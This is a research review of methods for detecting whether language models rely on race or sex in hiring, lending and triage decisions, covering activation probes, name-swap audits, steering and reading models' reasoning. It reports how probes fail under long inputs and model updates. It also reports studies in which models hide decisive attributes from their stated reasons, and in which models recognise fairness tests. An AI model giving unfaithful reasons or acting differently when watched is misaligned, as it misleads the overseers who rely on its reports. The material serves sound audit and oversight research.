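Gemma favoured White applicants when it had to infer race from names. When the profile stated race, it accepted only 18.75% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups. The bias had changed direction, so it is not surprising that a subspace learned from names did not fit the stated-race test.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency on a much larger scale. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or dialect. They measured how each cue shifted the answer to each question, then correlated the shifts.

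Different lists of names for the same group produced shifts that correlated at about 0.99, although the lists hardly overlapped. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but averaged only 0.49 between African American dialect and the other cues. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users under some cues and disfavour them under others.

The type of cue also mattered more than the group. Black and White versions of the same cue shifted answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.98, while different cues for the same group had an average correlation of 0.66. Part of this may come from adding any text to a prompt, whatever it says about the user. Even so, testing a monitor on a second list of names reveals little about whether it works with other kinds of cue. An employer that built its monitor on names should also test it on colleges, clubs, ways of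 writing and outright statements of group membership.

### A probe for how the prompt mentions demographics

A 2026 workshop paper, *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, had a different target. Language models wrote its 903 prompts, which were requests for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes fields. Some prompts mentioned a person's demographics as incidental administrative detail, while others subtly presented them as relevant to the decision. For example, the first kind might include a form that records an applicant's age, and the second a note in which someone wonders how a 58-year-old would fit into a young team.

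Linear probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen models learned to tell the two framings apart. The researchers trained the probes on prompts from one text generator and tested them on prompts from another, so a probe could not succeed just by learning one generator's habits. Most probes are tested less rigorously. These reached an AUROC of 0.93, substantially higher than the 0.82 for word counts and the 0.71 to 0.72 for standard sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate model. The best layer differed between Llama and Qwen.

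It is still not a test of reliance, because the label describes the prompt and would be the same whatever the model decided. A model might ignore the note about the young team, or it might rely on a detail that the prompt presents as incidental, as the models in the résumé study did with names. To connect framing with reliance, researchers could have the models decide all 903 cases with the demographic detail changed and check whether the probe's score predicts how far the margin moves. Until someone does, an employer could use such a probe to screen its own prompts and managers' notes for wording that invites discrimination, but not to judge whether a decision relied on a protected attribute.

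### Longer files

Google DeepMind's misuse probes are the clearest example of a monitor failing on longer text. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, then tested them on such requests buried in up to about a million tokens of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of the requests in short prompts and 99.13% of those in long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 9.98% and 87.88%, respectively.

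Averaging scores across all tokens dilutes the signal in long texts. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 in a résumé of 500 tokens and 0.002 in a file of 25,000. Using the highest score in the text avoids dilution, but a long text then has more chances to set off a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

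As a compromise, the team chose a probe that averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long texts did slightly better, missing 1.34% of the attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train. No probe was best on everything. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

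A hiring monitor that reads only the last token before the answer would avoid the averaging problem. A monitor that searches the whole file for signs of a person's sex would have a problem that cyberattack probes don't, because in a long file the highest-scoring window may be about somebody else, such as a referee, a co-borrower or the nurse who wrote the notes.

### Sparse autoencoders under shift

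*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that a named autoencoder feature, such as one for "woman" or "African-American", is more likely to survive a change of format than a direction of unlabelled numbers. It used 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. Under ordinary conditions, the autoencoder probe beat all the conventional methods on validation data in only 14 tasks, and adding it to the available methods slightly lowered average performance.

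Eight tasks were also tested on changed data. Three used translated text, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of language tests. Each test set had 300 examples. Plain logistic regression on the activations generally held up better than the autoencoder probe.

Irrelevant features explain part of the loss. When Kantamneni and colleagues dropped features that a language model had judged irrelevant, AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. A hiring monitor would face the same changes in language and names, so this result is another reason to measure reliance with a plain direction.

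### Updates to the model

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in 12 ways and applied the old probes to the new activations. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. Others fine-tuned it, which means training it further on new examples. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases after quantisation and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. About one probe in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after fine-tuning.

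The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Performance dropped sharply in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, such as personal details in a text, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse. Duan suggests that fine details occupy directions that further training easily displaces. An applicant's name is such a detail, so probes that detect race or sex from names may also be fragile.

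*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy on eight models developed from four base models. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. This agrees with Duan's result on the same task, because the probes were trained on the same set of prompts as Duan's most stable monitor. Neither study tested race or sex.

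A rotation that hardly affects a probe could still distort a reliance score. Suppose an update rotates the sex direction by 35°, and the model now responds only to the new direction while the monitor still neutralises the old one. The monitor's edit then moves an applicant only 82% (cos 35°) of the correct distance, in a direction to which the model responds only 82% as strongly. Measured reliance is therefore 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%, of its true value. The operator can easily correct this by running the stored test applications through the updated model and recomputing the group averages. The names on those applications already supply the labels.

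Duan also repaired old probes without new labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the probe the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases, though to count as a success, a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70.

### A threshold that drifts

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, so it can stay the same while the number of alarms changes substantially. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in one set. In a second set of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose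 from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any test.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. If the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the share above a threshold *T* is

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ) / *s*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1%. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean and flags 15%. The ranking of cases has not changed at all.

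Shire and Kim's check uses the same two quantities. The operator stores a set of harmless prompts, scores them again after an update, and estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of their scores. In the first set of models, across many layers, this caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to 1%. Mapping new activations onto old ones, as Duan did, often left the rate far from 1%.

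That last repair needs an extra step when used for a reliance monitor. A harmless request stays harmless after a model update, but a decision that did not depend on sex before the update may depend on it afterwards. If the updated model relies on sex more, scores on the stored applications will rise to reflect that. An employer that automatically reset its threshold to flag 1% of those applications would hide the change.

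### Moving a monitor to a different model

An employer that switches suppliers can't reuse its directions, because the new model's activations have different meanings and perhaps a different length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get round this by describing each case through its resemblance to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long list, *g*, and compute the angle between the case *x* and each anchor *a*:

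angle = arccos(*g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*)‖))

With 300 anchors, each case becomes a list of 300 angles, one per anchor, in any model. A probe trained on those angles in one model can then run on another, which only has to process the anchors once.

In each group of tasks, transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC that probes achieved on the model they were trained on. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Some transfers did much worse. On one set of trick questions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.731. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS 20B, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785. A safety probe scored 0.651 when it was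 moved both to a different model and from curated prompts to real conversations.

None of these tasks involved protected attributes. A portable probe for an applicant's sex seems feasible, since sex is a property of the text that both models read. But reliance depends on the model, and two models may rely on sex for different applicants. The maths task is the closest comparison, because its answer also depended on the individual model. Angles to anchors also don't supply a direction that a monitor could neutralise, so a new model would still need its own direction and tests.

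### A validation protocol

These results suggest how an employer or an outside auditor should test a monitor. The tester would start with a large set of matched pairs and record each pair's employer, job, form, length, language and type of cue. They would then build the direction, midpoint and threshold on the pairs from all employers but one, test on the employer left out, and repeat this for every employer. They should do the same for forms and types of cue.

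Splitting applications at random is much less informative, because the same employer's wording then appears in both halves. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), probes averaged an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar datasets and at best 0.918 on datasets left out of training. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01 across random splits, but 0.25 to 0.30 when the researchers left out a whole dataset at a time. An average would hide the very poor results on some datasets, so the auditor should also report the worst result for any single employer.

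For each held-out pair, the monitor's reliance score should match the change in margin that the cue caused. Closing the average gap between groups is not enough, because rejecting nearly everyone, as Gemma did, also closes it. The auditor should also check that neutralising leaves the overall acceptance rate roughly unchanged, and that editing a random direction in the same way does much worse. Thresholds should come from data unlike both the training and the test data. Kramár and colleagues drew harmless prompts for training and validation from different Google products, and tested only on coding prompts, which they had kept out of validation.

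The employer should repeat the check after every change to the model or the prompt, even a small change in wording. It would run the stored pairs through the new version, recompute the direction and midpoint, and compare the new margins with the old. If changing a name now moves the margin further than before, the model's reliance has grown and the employer needs to deal with that first. If the margins respond as before but the monitor's scores have moved, the employer can safely reset the threshold. Duan found that a simple predictor could rank probes by their risk of failure before anyone tested them, which would help a large employer decide which probes to check first.

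Between updates, the employer can track the mean and spread of the monitor's scores, separately for each group, since a rise for women and a fall for men could cancel out. It should do this for both stored and live applications. Scores on the stored applications should change only when the model, prompt or software changes, so a shift may reveal an update that the supplier did not announce. If only the live scores shift, the applicants, jobs or forms have probably changed. The employer should then rerun a sample of recent applications with the names changed, because the old test set can't show whether the monitor is accurate on the new cases.

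## How does internal monitoring compare with changing the input or reading the model's reasons?

The validation protocol above evaluates a monitor against how far the model's answer moves when the same application is submitted twice with only the cue to race or sex changed. An employer could run this matched-pair test on live decisions instead of monitoring activations. Where a name is the main cue, the employer usually should, because the test costs a fraction of a cent, works on rented models and measures the decision itself. Internal monitoring is more useful when there is no single cue to swap. Reading the model's written reasons costs less than either method but is much less reliable.

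### Identical applicants with different names

Economists used this test on employers before it was applied to language models. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names typical of White Americans and others under names typical of Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the White-associated names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.

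Employers would notice two identical résumés under different names, so these experiments could only compare averages. A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless the software supplies it, so the same model can evaluate the same résumé under both names. This gives a result for the individual application.

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real entry-level job postings and built four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. With *b* pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, *c* pairs in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *N* pairs in total,

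gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

The table gives six of the 14 models. A positive gap favours White-associated names.

| Model | Released | Only White-named candidate accepted (*b*) | Only Black-named candidate accepted (*c*) | Gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
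| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-associated names. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black-associated names, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

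Gao and colleagues judged significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that got different answers:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

This gives about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo, far more than chance would produce, and 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b, well within what chance would produce. Yet changing the name reversed the outcome for about one pair in nine with GPT-oss-120b, twice as many as with GPT-3.5-turbo. An auditor who looked only at the gap would miss these reversals and pass GPT-oss-120b.

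As with the mortgage pairs, some of those reversals might have happened with any change of name, and the audit did not swap names within a racial group to check. If reversals unrelated to race are equally common in both directions, they cancel in *b* − *c*, and at least 510 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 reversals were due to race. By the same reasoning, the minimum for GPT-oss-120b is only 39 of 2,803.

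### Audits that disagree about direction

Several other audits found that models favour women and minorities. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had eight models rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each rewritten to signal eight combinations of race and sex. Women scored moderately higher than men, and minority candidates generally scored higher than White ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a later version of the study with 11 models, which found differences in the same direction, often of just a few percentage points.

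*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to suggest attributes that might affect another model's decisions, then tested each suggestion with matched pairs. Of the effects tallied across hiring, loans and university admissions, all 22 for sex favoured women and all 21 for race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The hiring effects were about 3 to 5 points.

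Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in the training that follows initial learning from text. But only one of their models dates from 2023, and the teaching audit found the opposite direction in the same model family, GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues asked for a single word about a short structured profile, whereas Gaebler and colleagues provided a résumé and interview transcript and asked for a written summary before the score. This difference in tasks may matter as much as the model's age.

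The wording of the job advertisement matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, written by two employees of a Japanese recruitment company, tested six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Women got lower scores when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and wording about warmth and cooperation partly reversed this. Non-White candidates got lower scores when the advertisement asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities. The researchers stated each candidate's sex or race outright and found that this label was the main cause of the differences in scores.

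In lending, the direction of a model's bias can depend on whether it is asked about approval or the interest rate. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five downloadable models from 2024 and found that Black applicants were generally less likely to be approved, or were offered worse terms, than White applicants with the same finances. In their simplest test, a Black or White man with a given credit score walks into a bank. At low scores, Mistral offered the Black man a higher interest rate but also gave higher confidence to approving his loan. An auditor who checked only approvals would have concluded that this model favoured Black borrowers. The loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues measured only approvals, and found small effects in favour of women in five models and of minority applicants in two.

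*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four models on 210 résumés with names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste, and found little or no bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) audited five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between Black-associated and White-associated names was −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

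Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question explains why audits disagree. They did so because an earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. Their estimates ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

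They also found that the order of candidates mattered at least as much as race. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. When the models had to rank one application under four names, they tied all four every time, and later usually described the request as a fairness test. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so ties in such an obvious test don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference, or that they had none.

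Developers of a live monitor therefore can't assume which group a model will disfavour. The monitor should record the direction of each effect and test the exact model, prompt and type of answer that the employer uses.

### Running the test on live decisions

Suppose a rented model rejects an application from Emily. Software outside the model copies the application, replaces "Emily" with "Greg" and "she" with "he", sends the copy as a new request and compares the answers. If Greg gets an interview, the software holds Emily's rejection for a person to review. If the supplier also reports the probabilities of Yes and No, the software can compare the gap between them for each application and detect an effect too small to change the outcome.

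Changing the input requires only the ability to send requests, so an employer that rents a model can do it without the supplier's help. Because the changed copy is an ordinary application, the model's activations are ones it would produce in normal use. The model is also less likely to recognise a test than when it sees four identical résumés side by side.

The software should also send copies with other women's names. If Emily's application succeeds as Anna's, a yes for Greg says little about sex.

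*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows how much the flip rate can vary between models. Five models assigned urgency levels to emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of cases that were built from real hospital records and differed in the patient's sex and first name. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Gemini-3-Flash changed the level 11.7% of the time after the swap but only 0.4% of the time when given the same case again, so random variation explains little of its flip rate. However, this check does not measure how often another name of the same sex would change the level.

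When the urgency level changed, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Nemotron, which changed its answer most often, gave the man the less urgent level slightly more often.

Changing the input costs little. Arcuschin and colleagues paid $3,512 for about 2.29 million responses to altered applications, or 0.15 cents each, including written reasoning. At that rate, an employer that sent three copies of each application with women's names and three with men's would pay about 0.9 cents per applicant, or roughly $900 for 100,000 applicants. Adding race, age and disability would multiply the number of copies, but the employer could first test one swap per attribute and send more copies only if the answer changes.

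Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, built a live test of this kind for conventional scoring models. For each applicant *x*, it sets the protected attributes and their listed proxies to the values of the more successful group, giving *x*₀, and scores the case again:

shift = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*₀)

The test flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In US census records, the size of the shift identified flagged decisions with an AUROC of 0.963. An alternative score, the share of the model's reasoning that came from protected features, had an AUROC of only 0.265, worse than guessing, because it did not account for how close each applicant was to the threshold.

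The 0.963 looks better than it is because the same swap produces both the score and the label. It shows that large shifts tend to cross the threshold, but not that the flagged applicants suffered discrimination by some independent standard. The test also misses any unlisted proxy.

*BiasGuard* (2025) describes another black-box design, which adjusts the model's result as well as measuring it. The software generates synthetic versions of a case with the protected attribute inverted, then combines the model's answers to them with its original answer.

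Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, send no extra requests at all. Their monitor stores past decisions and raises an alarm when two similar people get different results, that is, when inputs *x* and *x*′ and outputs *z* and *z*′ satisfy

distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε and distance(*z*, *z*′) > δ

The monitor takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision and gives the reviewer the earlier cases for comparison. But a man with a résumé similar to a given woman's may never apply, and someone has to decide what makes two résumés similar.

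Swapping a protected attribute becomes harder when the input contains more cues to it. A résumé might mention a women's college, maternity leave and a softball team. Changing only the name would make the résumé very unusual for a man, but changing every cue may also change the applicant's qualifications. Arcuschin and colleagues used language models to rewrite applications, and a separate check discarded 42% of the candidate attributes because the rewrites altered something else. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases, such as those involving sex-linked conditions, because no sensible swap existed.

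A matched-pair test can also miss discrimination through cues it doesn't change. Gaebler and colleagues consider a model that strips out names and pronouns before making its recommendation. It would pass a test that changes only names, even if it marked applicants down for playing softball. An internal monitor might detect this, because neutralising the model's representation of sex removes what the model inferred from softball as well as from the name.

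### Why the verdict depends on the cue

Even a clean swap tests only the cue it changes. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is another account of the advice study described earlier, in which the effects of names, explicit labels, earlier conversations and dialect for the same group correlated at 0.49 to 0.99. The researchers expanded 501 questions, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss, to about 14,400. The highest correlations were between cues of the same type. For example, two collections of earlier conversations correlated at 0.92 with each other but at only about 0.7 with other types of cue.

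One reason for the differences is that models do not always infer the user's race from the cue. Unless a label stated the user's race, Llama-3.1 8B almost always guessed White when asked. It correctly identified Black users in 99.4% of cases with a label, but in only 14.8% with dialect, 5% to 12% with names and under 2% with earlier conversations. Its advice followed its guess more closely than the race the researchers had tried to signal. A test that uses names could therefore miss bias in a model that would treat the same person differently if it identified their race.

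Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses do not directly measure what the model represents. In other models, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes separated Black-associated from White-associated names almost perfectly. A model might represent the association internally and still answer "White" because most users are White. Gaebler and colleagues also found that models' accuracy at recognising the intended race and sex was mostly above 90% after changes throughout the application.

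Cues also carry information unrelated to race. Adding an earlier conversation raised the reading level of the text by about five school grades, and dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level affected the answers independently of race, so the apparent racial effect of dialect may partly come from simpler sentences.

In the triage audit, for example, changing only the stated sex was enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 underrate women's urgency more often than men's. Gemini-3-Flash showed this imbalance only when the name changed as well, so an audit that changed only the stated sex would have missed the problem in that model.

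Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues, choosing ones that people really produce, and controlling for whatever else they convey. A live test already partly meets the second recommendation because it starts from the applicant's own name and wording, but it must still use several cues and control for what else they convey.

### When steering finds more than the input test

Cyberey and colleagues compared input tests with steering along an internal direction on four tasks. The models decided whether to convict a defendant and whether to impose a life or death sentence, based on a single quoted remark; rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks; admitted or rejected invented university applicants; and answered medical exam questions. The study used three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three models specialised for law, finance and medicine.

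The input test changed the stated sex or race, the applicant's first name or the defendant's dialect. For the internal test, the researchers removed explicit labels or made them neutral, then steered the model along a direction for sex or race. They built the sex direction from sentences with gender stereotypes and the race direction from texts in two dialects, so neither came from loan or admissions files.

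In admissions and medicine, most differences on the input test were under one point and steering also showed little bias, so steering does not indicate bias in every domain. In credit, however, telling Llama-3.1-8B that an applicant was a woman instead of a man lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by 0.69 points, while steering gave a score of 5.11 in the same direction. In the courtroom test, conviction rates from Saul-7B, a legal model, differed by under 3 points between dialects, but steering towards the Black side gave a score of almost 20.

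These scores are on different scales. The steering score is the slope for one unit of steering, and the full range from the masculine to the feminine end is two units, so Llama's slope of 5.11 means a change of about 10 points from end to end. If the effect is linear, the words "female" and "male" moved the result by only about 7% of that range.

### A missed bias or an artefact

Cyberey and colleagues argue that the input test missed a real bias. To check this, they replaced the stated sex with first names. All four models in the credit test were less likely to rate applicants as bad risks when their names were more feminine. When only the most strongly gendered names were used, Llama's gap rose from 0.69 to 4.26 points. The finance model had rated women as riskier when their sex was stated, but it rated applicants with feminine names as less risky, which matches the steering result. Swapping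 names changes the input, so unrealistic activations can't explain these results.

The researchers also built a second set of directions from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups. For credit, the new sex direction gave −4.82 in Llama, close to the original direction's −5.11. The table compares the methods for race in the courtroom task. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants or a value towards the Black side of the direction.

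| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

The steering results always agree with each other in sign, while the input tests sometimes disagree. Cyberey and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage. Steering also disturbed the model's use of legitimate credit information less than the input tests did. The share of variation due to any one input changed by at most 0.01 with steering, compared with 0.02 when they stated the applicant's sex and 0.07 when they added names.

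The same table also supports the opposite reading, because Saul's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second direction, which came from a different layer and had a different scale. An auditor could have reported either number as the model's racial bias. The way researchers build the direction affects the size of a steering score, even when it doesn't change the sign.

Stating that a defendant was Black lowered convictions in every model, by 6 to 15 points, yet steering towards the Black side of the direction raised them. Training may have made the models cautious when race is explicit, and steering may bypass that caution. Or the direction may contain something besides race, such as informal language or low income, that was associated with Black speakers in both sets of texts. The two directions could then agree because both contain it. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models may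 classify some texts differently from the human labels, which could also explain the conflict between the two input tests.

The name check also has a weakness, because names may do more than signal sex. Llama's gap fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the names included those at least 90% associated with one sex, even though such names are still clearly male or female. The larger gap with only the most one-sided names may reflect the ethnicity, age or class associated with them. The larger disturbance to other inputs also suggests that the names had effects beyond signaling sex.

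For credit, the evidence supports a real effect that is larger than a simple label shows, but it doesn't support a gap of 5 or 10 points for typical applicants. For Saul, the 20-point result is too unstable to rely on. When steering and an input test disagree, an auditor should try stronger and different input cues, as Cyberey and colleagues did for credit, and treat the steering result as unconfirmed until one of those cues reproduces it.

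### Reading the model's reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or a second model could read it and flag any case where race or sex appears as a reason. This requires no access to activations, and the reasons are easy for a reviewer to understand.

A model's written reasoning can omit what determined its answer, and researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023. In both the hiring and clinical experiments described earlier, models made decisions that depended on race but never gave race as a reason in their explanations.

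Arcuschin and colleagues searched systematically for these omissions by looking for attributes that significantly changed a model's decisions but appeared as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs whose outcome flipped. In Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, for example, adding a sentence that linked the applicant to a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped pairs. In one flipped pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

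Mentioning an attribute does not show that the model relied on it either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and described one applicant as a likely minority based on her name. In admissions it sometimes counted diversity as a strength, but in loan decisions it noted demographics and called them irrelevant. A keyword search would flag those loan decisions whether or not race affected them.

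A model's failure to mention a protected attribute is even weaker evidence that it ignored the attribute if someone has told it not to mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer political questions while posing as a Democrat or a Republican. It mentioned the role in 18% to 89% of responses, depending on the role. When they told it never to mention the role, mentions fell to zero, but the role affected its answers at least as much as before. An employer or supplier could keep a protected attribute out of the model's stated reasons in the same way.

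More reasoning does not reliably help. A model trained to reason at length omitted influential attributes about as often as a related model without that training. Brief reasoning removed the hiring gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's conditions. In the triage audit, however, step-by-step reasoning increased flips in four of five models and made all five agree less with human triage decisions.

A model's stated reasons are still useful for catching openly stated bias and contradictions. Roy and colleagues found that models' hiring decisions often diverged from their stated justifications. If a model rejects a candidate who meets every requirement in its written assessment, the decision deserves review, whatever the cause.

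### Choosing between the methods

An employer could combine the methods by screening every case with a name swap, using an internal monitor where cues to a protected attribute are scattered through the file, and keeping the model's written reasons for the reviewer. The table's costs for input changes and written reasons come from the experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues.

| | Internal monitoring | Changing the input | Reading the reasons |
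|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's activations, and the ability to edit them | Ability to send requests | The model's written reasoning |
| Cost per decision | Up to one extra pass through the model per attribute | About 0.15 cents per altered copy | About 0.02 cents for a second model to check one attribute, plus the cost of writing the reasons |
| What a positive result shows | The score depends on a direction associated with the attribute | The answer changes with this particular cue | The model mentioned the attribute or gave it as a reason |
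| Typical failure | The direction contains something else, or the edit creates unrealistic activations | The test misses other cues, or any change of name would have flipped the answer | The reasons omit the attribute, or mention it without using it |

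## How often would an alarm be right, and what could follow from it?

Most alarms would probably be false unless the monitor were very accurate, because decisions that depend on a protected attribute are likely to be a small minority. A single alarm is therefore a reason to review an application again, but seldom enough to overturn the decision. Scores from thousands of decisions can show much more, such as whether the model relies on sex at all when it screens for a given job.

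### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose a model makes 10,000 hiring decisions, and its reliance on sex changes the outcome in 200 of them. The monitor catches 80% of those 200 and also flags 5% of the other 9,800. That makes 160 true alarms and 490 false ones, so about a quarter of the alarms are right. If the monitor flags 1% of the 9,800 instead of 5%, there are 98 false alarms and about 62% of all alarms are right. In both cases the monitor misses 40 of the 200.

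All of these rates are assumptions. There is no known field measurement of how often real decisions depend on a protected attribute, or of how often a monitor of this kind is wrong. If *p* is the share of decisions with decisive reliance, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *p* *c* / (*p* *c* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

| Decisive cases in 10,000 | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
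|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 200 | 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

The closest evidence on *p* comes from matched-pair tests. The decision flipped in about 1.5% of pairs in the mortgage test and 10% to 44% in the triage audit, though race or sex may not have caused every flip. The same monitor's alarms could therefore be mostly wrong in one workplace and mostly right in another. The third row is also optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer true cases.

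### No answer key

Measuring *c* or *f* requires knowing which decisions depended on sex. Nobody knows this for a real applicant, because she applied once, under one name, and there is no decision on the same application under a different name to compare. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an article on human oversight in EU law, points out that judging a decision to be biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. Later events don't reveal that outcome. A rejected applicant never does the job, and a borrower's default shows that the loan was a bad risk but not whether race affected its approval.

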